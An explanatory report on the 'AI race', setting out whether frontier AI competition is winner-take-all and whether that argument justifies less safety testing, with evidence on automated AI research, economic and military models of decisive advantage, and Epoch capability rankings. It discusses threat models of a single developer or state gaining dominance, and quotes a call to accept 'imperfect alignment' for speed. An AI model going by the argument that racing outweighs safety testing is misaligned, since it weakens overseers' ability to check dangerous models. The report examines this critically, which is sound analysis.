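# Is AI competition winner-take-all, and does the answer justify testing less for safety?

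## What would it mean for one developer to win the AI race?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the states that host them, to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The American developers usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and DeepSeek is the best known of the Chinese developers. Calling it a race implies a policy argument. If the first to arrive gains a large and lasting advantage, then each week a developer spends checking a model for dangers is a week in which a rival might get there first. Some developers and officials conclude that developers should do less checking, or at least less of anything that slows the work. The strength of that argument depends on what there is to win and whether one developer can win all of it.

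President Donald Trump summed up the case for winning the AI race on 13 September 2026, when he said that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). A reporter had asked whether he favoured a slowdown or regulation, a day after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Calls AI 'Bigger Than Oil' In the Race Against China* quotes him using nearly the same words in an earlier interview, where he also called AI "bigger than the internet by many times". On 14 September he repeated the slogan in a social media post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), and added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and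 smart president.

He has since changed his position on guardrails, but apparently not his view of the race. On 20 November, after returning from a meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when they would apply. At the same press conference he ranked the United States first and China second and said that "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Sada El-Balad's Arabic-language report *ترامب* says that on another occasion he applied the slogan to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), telling reporters in Washington that whoever wins that race wins.

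The Harvard economist Jason Furman holds nearly the opposite view. "I don't think there is a finish line," he told an interviewer in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), and without one "there's no such thing as winning the race". He expects the race to continue indefinitely, with each country learning from and copying the other, and he suspects that fewer and fewer users will need the very best model. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where he said having the best system matters a great deal and the second best may not work.

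Trump and Furman disagree somewhat less than their slogans suggest, because they mean different things by "winning." Trump is talking about countries, and about power as well as money. Furman is talking mostly about markets and the wider economy, and he grants part of Trump's point about security. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that none of the four American developers has defined in a filing what winning would be. A lead on a public benchmark doesn't necessarily bring in revenue, and businesses may run a cheap model that tops no reasoning test.

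### The prize and how it divides

In this report, the frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A lead is the time a rival needs to match the leader's present capability. If a rival needs six months to build a model as good as the leader's current one, the lead is six months, even if the leader builds a better one in the meantime. The prize is whatever a developer or state gains by arriving first.

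The size of a developer's lead doesn't determine how much the developer gains from it. A developer could be a year ahead and gain little because its customers are content with last year's quality. Even a three-week lead could bring enormous gains if it were long enough to shut everyone else out.

The prize comes in two forms, commercial and strategic. The commercial prize is revenue, market leadership and wealth for the leading company's shareholders. The strategic prize is military and political dominance. In the extreme case, the winner would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals, including states. Two companies can both grow rich from AI in the same decade, but two states cannot both hold military superiority over each other. Furman makes this point about cybersecurity and military matters, where he says a system's capability counts only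 relative to the rival's.

The two prizes may also go to different winners. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, much commercial value may change hands while the position of the United States against China stays roughly the same. So an American company can't judge how much to fear a domestic rival just from how much the United States could lose to China. Furman adds another kind of gain, the benefit to the whole economy, which he thinks depends on how people use AI in their jobs and much less on which country reached the frontier first.

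In a winner-take-all contest, the first to arrive gets nearly the whole prize, while in a winner-take-most contest, the first gets by far the largest part but others survive on the rest. Furman applies the second term to the big internet businesses, Google in search and Meta in social networking. He says the valuations and spending of today's AI companies are what one would expect from firms trying to repeat that success, but he considers it an open question whether they can.

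The alternative to both is fragmented competition, in which several suppliers keep substantial shares, or different suppliers lead in different tasks or parts of the industry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes the contest between the United States and China this way. After Trump called AI a winner-take-all race while defending an executive order against state AI laws, Marcus responded in *The core misconception that is driving American AI policy* by comparing the contest to the one between Coke and Pepsi, which have competed for decades without either taking the market. He argues, partly on political grounds, that neither country's companies could lose all their customers, even to a cheaper competitor, because either government can keep the other country's servers out of its military and hospitals.

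### Four layers of competition

The AI industry has at least four layers, and each could concentrate or split on its own, so neither "winner-take-all" nor "fragmented" has to be true of AI as a whole.

- **Models**: the trained systems themselves, and the research that goes into them.
- **Compute**: the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run models.
- **Standards**: the technical conventions and the rules, public or private, by which people build, connect and judge AI systems.
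- **Deployment**: the work of getting models into use by consumers, businesses, hospitals and armies.

In much of the public argument, people switch between these layers without saying so. Trump's remarks on data centres concern compute. A workplace assistant that plugs into a company's existing software, an example from International Business Times, is a success in deployment even if the underlying model is ordinary. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, lists cost, efficiency and freely downloadable models alongside raw performance as ways for a country to gain influence, and treats writing the rules as a separate contest.

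Economists have a standard measure for how far a market has concentrated, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopolist has a share of 100, and 100 squared is 10,000, the highest possible value. Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the sales of AI models:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

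Suppose also that two suppliers hold 90 and 10 percent of the sales of the chips on which all four developers depend:

90² + 10² = 8,100 + 100 = 8,200

Squaring gives large shares a heavy weight, so the supplier with 90 percent accounts for 8,100 of the 8,200 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value. The model layer in this example is about as concentrated as a market with 3.3 equal firms, and the chip layer as one with 1.2. The same industry can therefore look highly competitive to someone who examines only models and close to a monopoly to someone who examines only chips.

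The index has limits that matter for AI. It can give quite different values for the same companies depending on whether it uses shares of revenue, users or downloads. It also measures the market at a single point in time, so an index of 8,200 could describe one supplier that has held its position for ten years or two suppliers that trade places every year.

"Whoever wins AI wins" is fully true only if success in one layer carries over to the others. The White House asserted such a link in its 2025 AI Action Plan. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," it wrote, adding that broad economic and military benefits would follow. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes this passage to dispute it. If success doesn't carry over, one country could have the best models while another country's cheaper models run in most of the world's offices, and it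 would be hard to say which had won.

### The argument for testing less

Safety testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. Politicians who invoke the race seldom object to testing by name. They object to regulation, or to a slowdown. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Homeland Security News Wire also quotes, wants to beat China by out-innovating it and not by saddling developers with "European style regulations". But the reasoning extends to testing easily enough, since a test that holds up training or release costs time whether or not a law requires it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

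1. Rivals will build advanced AI anyway, whatever this developer does.
2. The first to build it gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Testing takes enough time to cost the developer first place.
4. A rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of skipping the tests.

The conclusion is that the developer should test less. It depends on all four premises, but its defenders often state only one or two.

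People who otherwise disagree accept that rivals will build it anyway (premise 1). Amodei wants the industry to pace itself, yet Kumari reports his view that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects could move ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, has challenged the premise. In a post that the Associated Press quotes, he answered calls for regulation from Amodei and his peers by telling them that they set the pace themselves, and that if they want no superintelligence they need only agree among themselves not to build it. Any one of those executives could reply that his own restraint does not bind the others. The premise would be much weaker under a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or a duty to test that binds every competitor. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about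 AI, told the Associated Press that he hopes for something similar between the United States and China, a "mutual slowing".

The claim of a large and lasting advantage (premise 2) is a longer version of Trump's slogan. The Democratic senator Chuck Schumer has made it too, warning that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Companies usually express the same belief in more technical terms. According to Mint's opinion piece *Data-centre slowdown*, many in the industry think the first lab with a fully self-improving model will take a permanent lead, though the columnist doubts it.

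Whether testing makes a developer lose first place (premise 3) depends on whether the delay is longer than the developer's lead. A month of tests does not lose a developer first place if its nearest rival is six months behind, but it may well do so if the rival is two weeks behind. A shorter testing programme could therefore preserve a lead that a longer one would lose, and a company could fall behind a domestic rival while its country stays ahead. Pete Hegseth, then Secretary of Defense, did not compare the delay with the lead when he called military AI a race in which "speed wins".

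The judgement that a rival's victory would be worse (premise 4) attracts the strongest rhetoric. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Vice President JD Vance has spoken of Americans ending up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Hegseth came closest to making the comparison directly, saying that the country must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not fully match those of the people in charge of it. The premise can also apply to American rivals. Mint's columnist suspects that the heads of the leading American labs do not trust one another with so much power either, and a chief executive who thinks that way can make the same argument against a competitor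 in San Francisco.

These premises depend to different degrees on the structure of competition. The claim about the first developer's advantage is entirely about structure. The claim about lost time depends on the size of the developer's lead, because any delay is damaging when rivals are close. Whether rivals will build the technology anyway depends partly on how many there are and whether one rule could cover them all. Comparing a rival's victory with an untested model mainly requires judging the rival's intentions and how dangerous the model is. The comparison also depends on the claim about advantage, because a rival that comes first in a divided market gains little.

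When asked about American leaders who say that China makes slowing down impossible, Furman called their argument "one part sincerity" and "one part convenient rationalization". Transformer traces the convenient part back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. That history is a reason to check the argument's premises carefully, though the motives of its advocates don't determine whether those premises are true.

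### Many racers, one prize

The number of competitors in a contest is separate from its decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in time or capability determines who gets the prize. People often confuse the two when they respond to talk of a winner by saying that the field is crowded. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one developer finishes a month ahead of the next. In a highly decisive contest, the leader gets all 100 and the runner-up gets nothing. In a much less decisive one, the leader might get 55 and the runner-up 45, so coming second means getting 10 less.

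Neither case depends on the number of competitors. A market split evenly among ten laboratories has an HHI of only 1,000, but all ten may be chasing a patent that only one can hold. Two companies that split a market evenly give it an HHI of 5,000, and they may keep splitting it for decades, whichever releases the better product in a given year. If the belief that Mint's columnist describes is right, AI resembles the patent race, with many developers after one indivisible prize. Trump and Marcus both see the same two countries in front, but Trump infers that one of them will win, while Marcus infers that neither can.

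## Why might the first developer take everything?

The first developer might take everything because AI can do AI research. A company whose models did much of its research could improve those models faster, and the improved models would then be better at research. If one company reached this point a few months before the others, its lead might grow, whereas leads in most industries shrink. The company, or the government behind it, could then use its better models to gain wealth or build weapons that nobody else could match.

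This argument concludes that the first developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination", in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A company could make 80 percent of the world's AI sales and still fall far short of that.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects that once Washington and Beijing take artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people) seriously, both will see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being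 permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes his conclusion, quotes this passage and a 2026 post by Hunter Ash. Ash argues that the country in second place could never recover, because it can answer a nuclear attack with weapons it already has but can't start building a superintelligence once its rival's is running.

For the first developer to take everything, AI has to take over most of AI research, and the leader's progress has to speed up as a result. Rivals must fail to get the same speed-up in time. The leader must then turn its better models into economic or military power before anyone stops it.

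### How a three-month lead could grow

Suppose capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A developer three months ahead then has a model about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) as capable as its rival's. If both keep that pace, the ratio stays at 1.7.

Now suppose the leader automates its research and starts doubling every two months, while the follower still needs four. Over a year the leader doubles six times and grows 64-fold, and the follower doubles three times and grows 8-fold. The gap becomes 1.7 × 64 ÷ 8, or about 13.5. At its own pace, the follower would now need 15 months to reach the leader's present level, up from three months a year earlier.

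The result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower goes a whole year without a speed-up of its own. A rival three months behind would ordinarily get the same speed-up three months later. The table shows how the gap changes if it does.

| What happens during the year | Capability gap after a year | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 1.7 | 3 months |
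| Leader speeds up at once, follower after 3 months | 2.8 | 3 months |
| Leader speeds up at once, follower after 6 months | 4.8 | 4.5 months |
| Leader speeds up at once, follower never | 13.5 | 15 months |

If the follower makes the same progress three months later, it stays three months behind, but the capability gap widens because three months now bring more progress than before. The follower could therefore be "permanently left behind," in Aschenbrenner's words, in two ways. It might never get the speed-up, or progress might become so fast that even an unchanged three-month lag is enough for the leader to win outright.

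This arithmetic measures capability by task length, which is only a proxy for power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the research organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for "at least" 16 hours. A system 13.5 times better by that measure could handle tasks of about 216 hours, or a little over five working weeks. That would be very useful to its owner, but we can't infer from a doubling time whether it would let the owner disarm a rival whose models can handle two-day tasks.

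### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how much AI research AI now does. In its R&D Automation Index, it grades its research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 ("leads"), the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at least collaborative, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

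Anthropic concedes some weaknesses in the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that companies lack a standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. Anthropic's earlier evidence was even weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that in early 2026 the company judged how far its model could automate research mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

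The 26 percent figure also doesn't show how much faster the company works. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The real effect could be larger than 1.35, since people also work faster on the tasks they share with the model. But Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, have reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI.

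Spending at OpenAI points the same way as Anthropic's index. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but spending is an input to research, and the argument for a runaway leader is about research output.

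Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. Their test is whether progress would keep accelerating with the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. It would if the product of three quantities exceeded one:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

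One estimate puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. It puts the capability gain from better algorithms at 6.5, based on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Each additional point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

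Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers estimated it themselves.

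That is the best available reason to think the loop was not self-sustaining by September 2026, but not a very strong one. The 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the researchers who estimated it believe the gain per point has been rising, so the latest models could be worth considerably more. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), written by two of those researchers, says that various bottlenecks could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of them and a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

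Other observers are more doubtful. In May, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. METR ran a more controlled test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each one-percent gain took roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

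Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for results like that one. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. A new agent may produce a burst of improvements and then stall until a better agent arrives. If so, a company could see rapid gains for a few weeks after each new model without any lasting change in its pace of progress.

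*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes parallel from recursive acceleration. With more workers running in parallel, progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last. The paper calls self-improvement recursive only if each system in a sequence reduces the work needed for the next improvement. Running 30,000 agents could therefore produce parallel acceleration without recursion. A rival with enough money can buy parallel workers too, so parallel acceleration does much less to protect a lead than recursive acceleration would.

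Forecasts don't settle the question. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029, and the median practised forecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That is a different question, because a system could build its successor unaided without doing it any faster. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* makes a bolder near-term prediction, that automation will expand each leading lab's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

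### Can the leader keep the speed-up to itself?

A self-sustaining loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for one developer to pull away. Whether one does depends on how fast the leader improves relative to its rivals. Even a modest speed-up widens a company's lead for as long as no other company has it, though a much larger one may leave the order unchanged if every company gets it within weeks. The leading companies' models were closely clustered as recently as March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

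Rivals can catch up without repeating the leader's work. They can hire its staff, read its papers, or sometimes learn enough from an announcement. According to Forethought's essay, a single published graph of performance against computing time made it much easier to reproduce systems like OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Rivals can also train on the outputs of a model that the leader sells (distillation) or steal the model itself. A 2024 essay in Palladium argued that so much information leaks in the field that Chinese labs were probably close to parity in knowing how to build the best models. It placed the American advantage in the trained models themselves and the infrastructure for running them.

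The leader could respond by selling only its second-best model, or nothing at all. That would prevent distillation, but the leader would give up revenue that pays for chips and leave customers to competitors. To stop diffusion across borders, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought regards diffusion as the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the others, and doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to prevent diffusion.

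Supporters of the strong case reply that automation itself would stop the leaks. In a LessWrong comment under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argues that once AIs do the research, no human will have sensitive knowledge, so there will be no human spies. The reader also expects cyberattacks to become much harder against a developer that is further into the explosion. This is plausible for a company at AL5. It is less convincing for a company where people still direct or share about three quarters of the work, which is when the lead would have to start growing and the leader would first need to keep its secrets.

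Shortages of compute could hold the leader back even if nothing leaked. A lab needs chips to test each idea, so a hundred thousand automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. Some better algorithms also pay off only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which A stands for algorithms, T for training compute and C for capability:

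C = min(A, T) × T

While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A passes T, capability stalls at T², and better algorithms don't help until the company gets more compute. An automated lab would then exhaust its advantage quickly. It might avoid this if AI learned to get more from each experiment, or if the lab's superior results attracted the money to buy more chips. In the second case, companies would be competing over compute rather than research, and the one with the best models may not be the strongest competitor.

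Progress may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think that a near-term acceleration is more likely in "narrow" capabilities, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in the broad abilities that most of the economy depends on. A developer could then be far ahead in proving theorems but roughly level with its rivals in running a factory.

### Could better models make one country or company dominant?

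Forethought has worked through the purely economic route, in which the leader simply outgrows everyone else. Under ordinary exponential growth, relative sizes stay fixed: if the American economy is eight times the British one and both grow at the same rate, it remains eight times as large. AGI might change this, because a country could turn output into more AI labour, which produces more output. Forethought models such growth with the equation

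Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The larger economy's share then rises towards the whole.

Trade could keep the leading country from outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States has about 25 percent of world output, and the countries with the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and grow faster than it does. One country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks a country could conceivably reach that share, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Since no country makes everything it needs, cutting itself off from trade might temporarily reduce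 a country's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought thinks a government could accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster. After accounting for diffusion, Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) used a more elaborate model to simulate two competing economies, one with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in AI technology, deployment and hardware. He ran thousands of combinations of assumptions over 20 simulated years. The two economies converged again in about 20 percent of the runs, whatever the length of the head start. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in between 39 and 62 percent of the runs, and more often with longer head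 starts. In the remaining runs, the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

These percentages are shares of simulated runs and shouldn't be read as probabilities. The most important assumption is whether a technology gap feeds its own growth. Sytsma drew the value for this evenly from −0.30 to 0.5, and any value above zero means an intelligence explosion, so his choice of range put an explosion in about 62 percent of the runs (0.5 ÷ 0.8). He derived the top of the range by supposing that only the leader automates its research and that it keeps a quarter of the resulting speed-up after rivals imitate it. Those two suppositions are much of what is in dispute.

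In the model, an explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap. Without one, the leader could still pull away by reinvesting its income in hardware, but this was rare and slower. Even with an explosion, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to develop. The model also leaves out failures of control and assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour completely.

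Overtaking the rest of the world would be harder for a single company. Forethought imagines a firm with a monopoly on frontier AI that has acquired $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its monopoly lasts another nine months, its capital has to double every month to overtake everyone else's ($1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion). Forethought estimates that just after AGI, capital would double about once a year. At that rate the firm would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world stood still. Forethought adds in a later note that the scenario is somewhat more plausible because AI fresh from a software explosion would be much stronger than early AGI, but overall it still calls the scenario "plausible" but "unlikely".

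Military dominance might take less time to achieve than economic dominance, because a state doesn't have to be richer than its rivals to disarm them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence. Either would remove the nuclear deterrent that now protects weaker states. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, replies that such schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics note that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production. If building a missile defence takes five years, a 15-month lead in models won't be enough by itself, since the rival will have comparable models long before the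 system works. Cyberweapons are an exception because software doesn't need a factory, so a short lead seems most dangerous there.

### Would rivals let the leader win?

Both Forethought's essay and the LessWrong reply either leave out a physical attack on the leader or explicitly assume there won't be one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang centre *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on that possibility. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it could succeed, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and hold that it already describes the superpowers' position. If they are right, a country can develop the technology first and still be unable to gain strategic dominance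 from it.

For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the danger in time. Satellites can see the enrichment plants and missile silos that nuclear programmes need, but software progress could accelerate inside data centres without changing how they look, and outside economists are still asking the labs for the basic figures that would reveal it. Delay may also make a response less effective. Sytsma tested a strong package of controls on chips, supply chains and infrastructure, imposed once the leader's income was five times the follower's. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Bombing a data centre is more drastic and might succeed where those controls failed, but a rival would still have to decide early, on poor evidence, to attack a country that may have nuclear weapons.

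The leader can't count on that hesitation, however. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The Palladium essay similarly argues that if China's leaders accepted the American claim that losing the AI race means permanent subjugation, they might move first to seize Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Belief in a winner-take-all race could therefore bring on an attack even if the belief were false.

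Two American companies are unlikely to use military force against each other, but one that came close to overwhelming economic power would alarm the US government well before it alarmed any other. Forethought expects such a company to spend heavily on lobbying and on fighting antitrust cases. It also notes that officials would have strong national security reasons to step in, because industrial capacity on that scale can be converted into military power.

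## How far ahead is the leading model, and for how long?

By the best public measure, the leading model at the start of September 2026 was about three weeks ahead of its nearest rival from another company. Since early 2024, most models that reached first place have stayed there for only a month or two. Companies have kept the lead for longer. OpenAI held it for nearly all of the 21 months to June 2026, mostly by releasing new models that overtook its older ones. If automated research does let a leading company pull further ahead, it would start with a small advantage, unless the companies' unreleased models are much further apart than their released ones.

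### How Epoch's index ranks models

These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. No single benchmark can rank models for long, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones.

To work out which benchmarks are harder, Epoch borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The core of the method is an equation for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

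expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all these quantities together from every score it has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method in full. Epoch can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. For example, if a 2023 model and a 2024 model share one benchmark, and the 2024 model shares a harder one with a 2026 model, Epoch can place all three on the same scale.

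Epoch AI set the scale of its Capabilities Index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### Seventeen changes of leader

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from then until the summer of 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

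The Decoder is only partly right to read this as a sign of much fiercer competition. In Epoch's data of 1 September, the lead passed from one company to another in only nine of the 17 changes. In the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another. Between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI led for all but 39 of 635 days, and Google led for those 39 in two short spells. Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Fable 5. The table gives each major developer's best score in the same data.

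| Developer | Best model | Released in 2026 | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
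| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

Anthropic's margin over OpenAI was 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The intervals for the two models overlap almost entirely, so these scores can't establish that Fable 5 is better. Both companies were four to seven points ahead of everyone else, or three to six months of progress at the same rate.

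The count of lead changes is also unstable, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which it warns may shift old scores slightly. In its data from late May, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9, which would have put Google first for two weeks in February and March. By September, Gemini's score had fallen to 154.6, and the data no longer showed Google in the lead for those two weeks.

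Newer models have since passed these scores. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, puts the frontier at 174 and counts 12 changes of leading laboratory. It uses a different edition of the index, which scores GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with the table's. By 20 November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, had ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index. Google had just released Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on its Gemini 4 Carbon.

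### What a small gap means

Percentage gaps between ECI scores don't mean much, because Epoch chose the scale's zero point. Fable 5 scores 3 percent higher than Kimi K3, but the gap would be 9 percent (62.5 against 57.3) if Epoch had fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50 points instead of 130 and 150. The economist Brad DeLong relies on such percentages in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, where he infers that AI is no longer winner-take-all if the top model's lead on the index has really shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent. Converting the gap from points into months of progress avoids the dependence on the zero point, though it assumes that progress is steady.

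Some other rankings use Elo ratings, which come from chess. They depend on head-to-head comparisons, so a gap translates into a chance of winning:

chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A 22-point gap gives the higher-rated model a 53 percent chance of winning a comparison, an edge most users would struggle to notice in a few conversations. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a far larger gap on GDPval-AA, its test of professional work, where Fable 5 was rated 1818 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1531. That 287-point gap implies that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 84 percent of the time. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that Elo gaps measure only the chance of beating another competitor. A model could win 84 percent of comparisons by being slightly better nearly every time, in which case a customer might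 not pay much extra for it.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best ones have recently been mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap a good deal. But OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba has moved towards closed ones.

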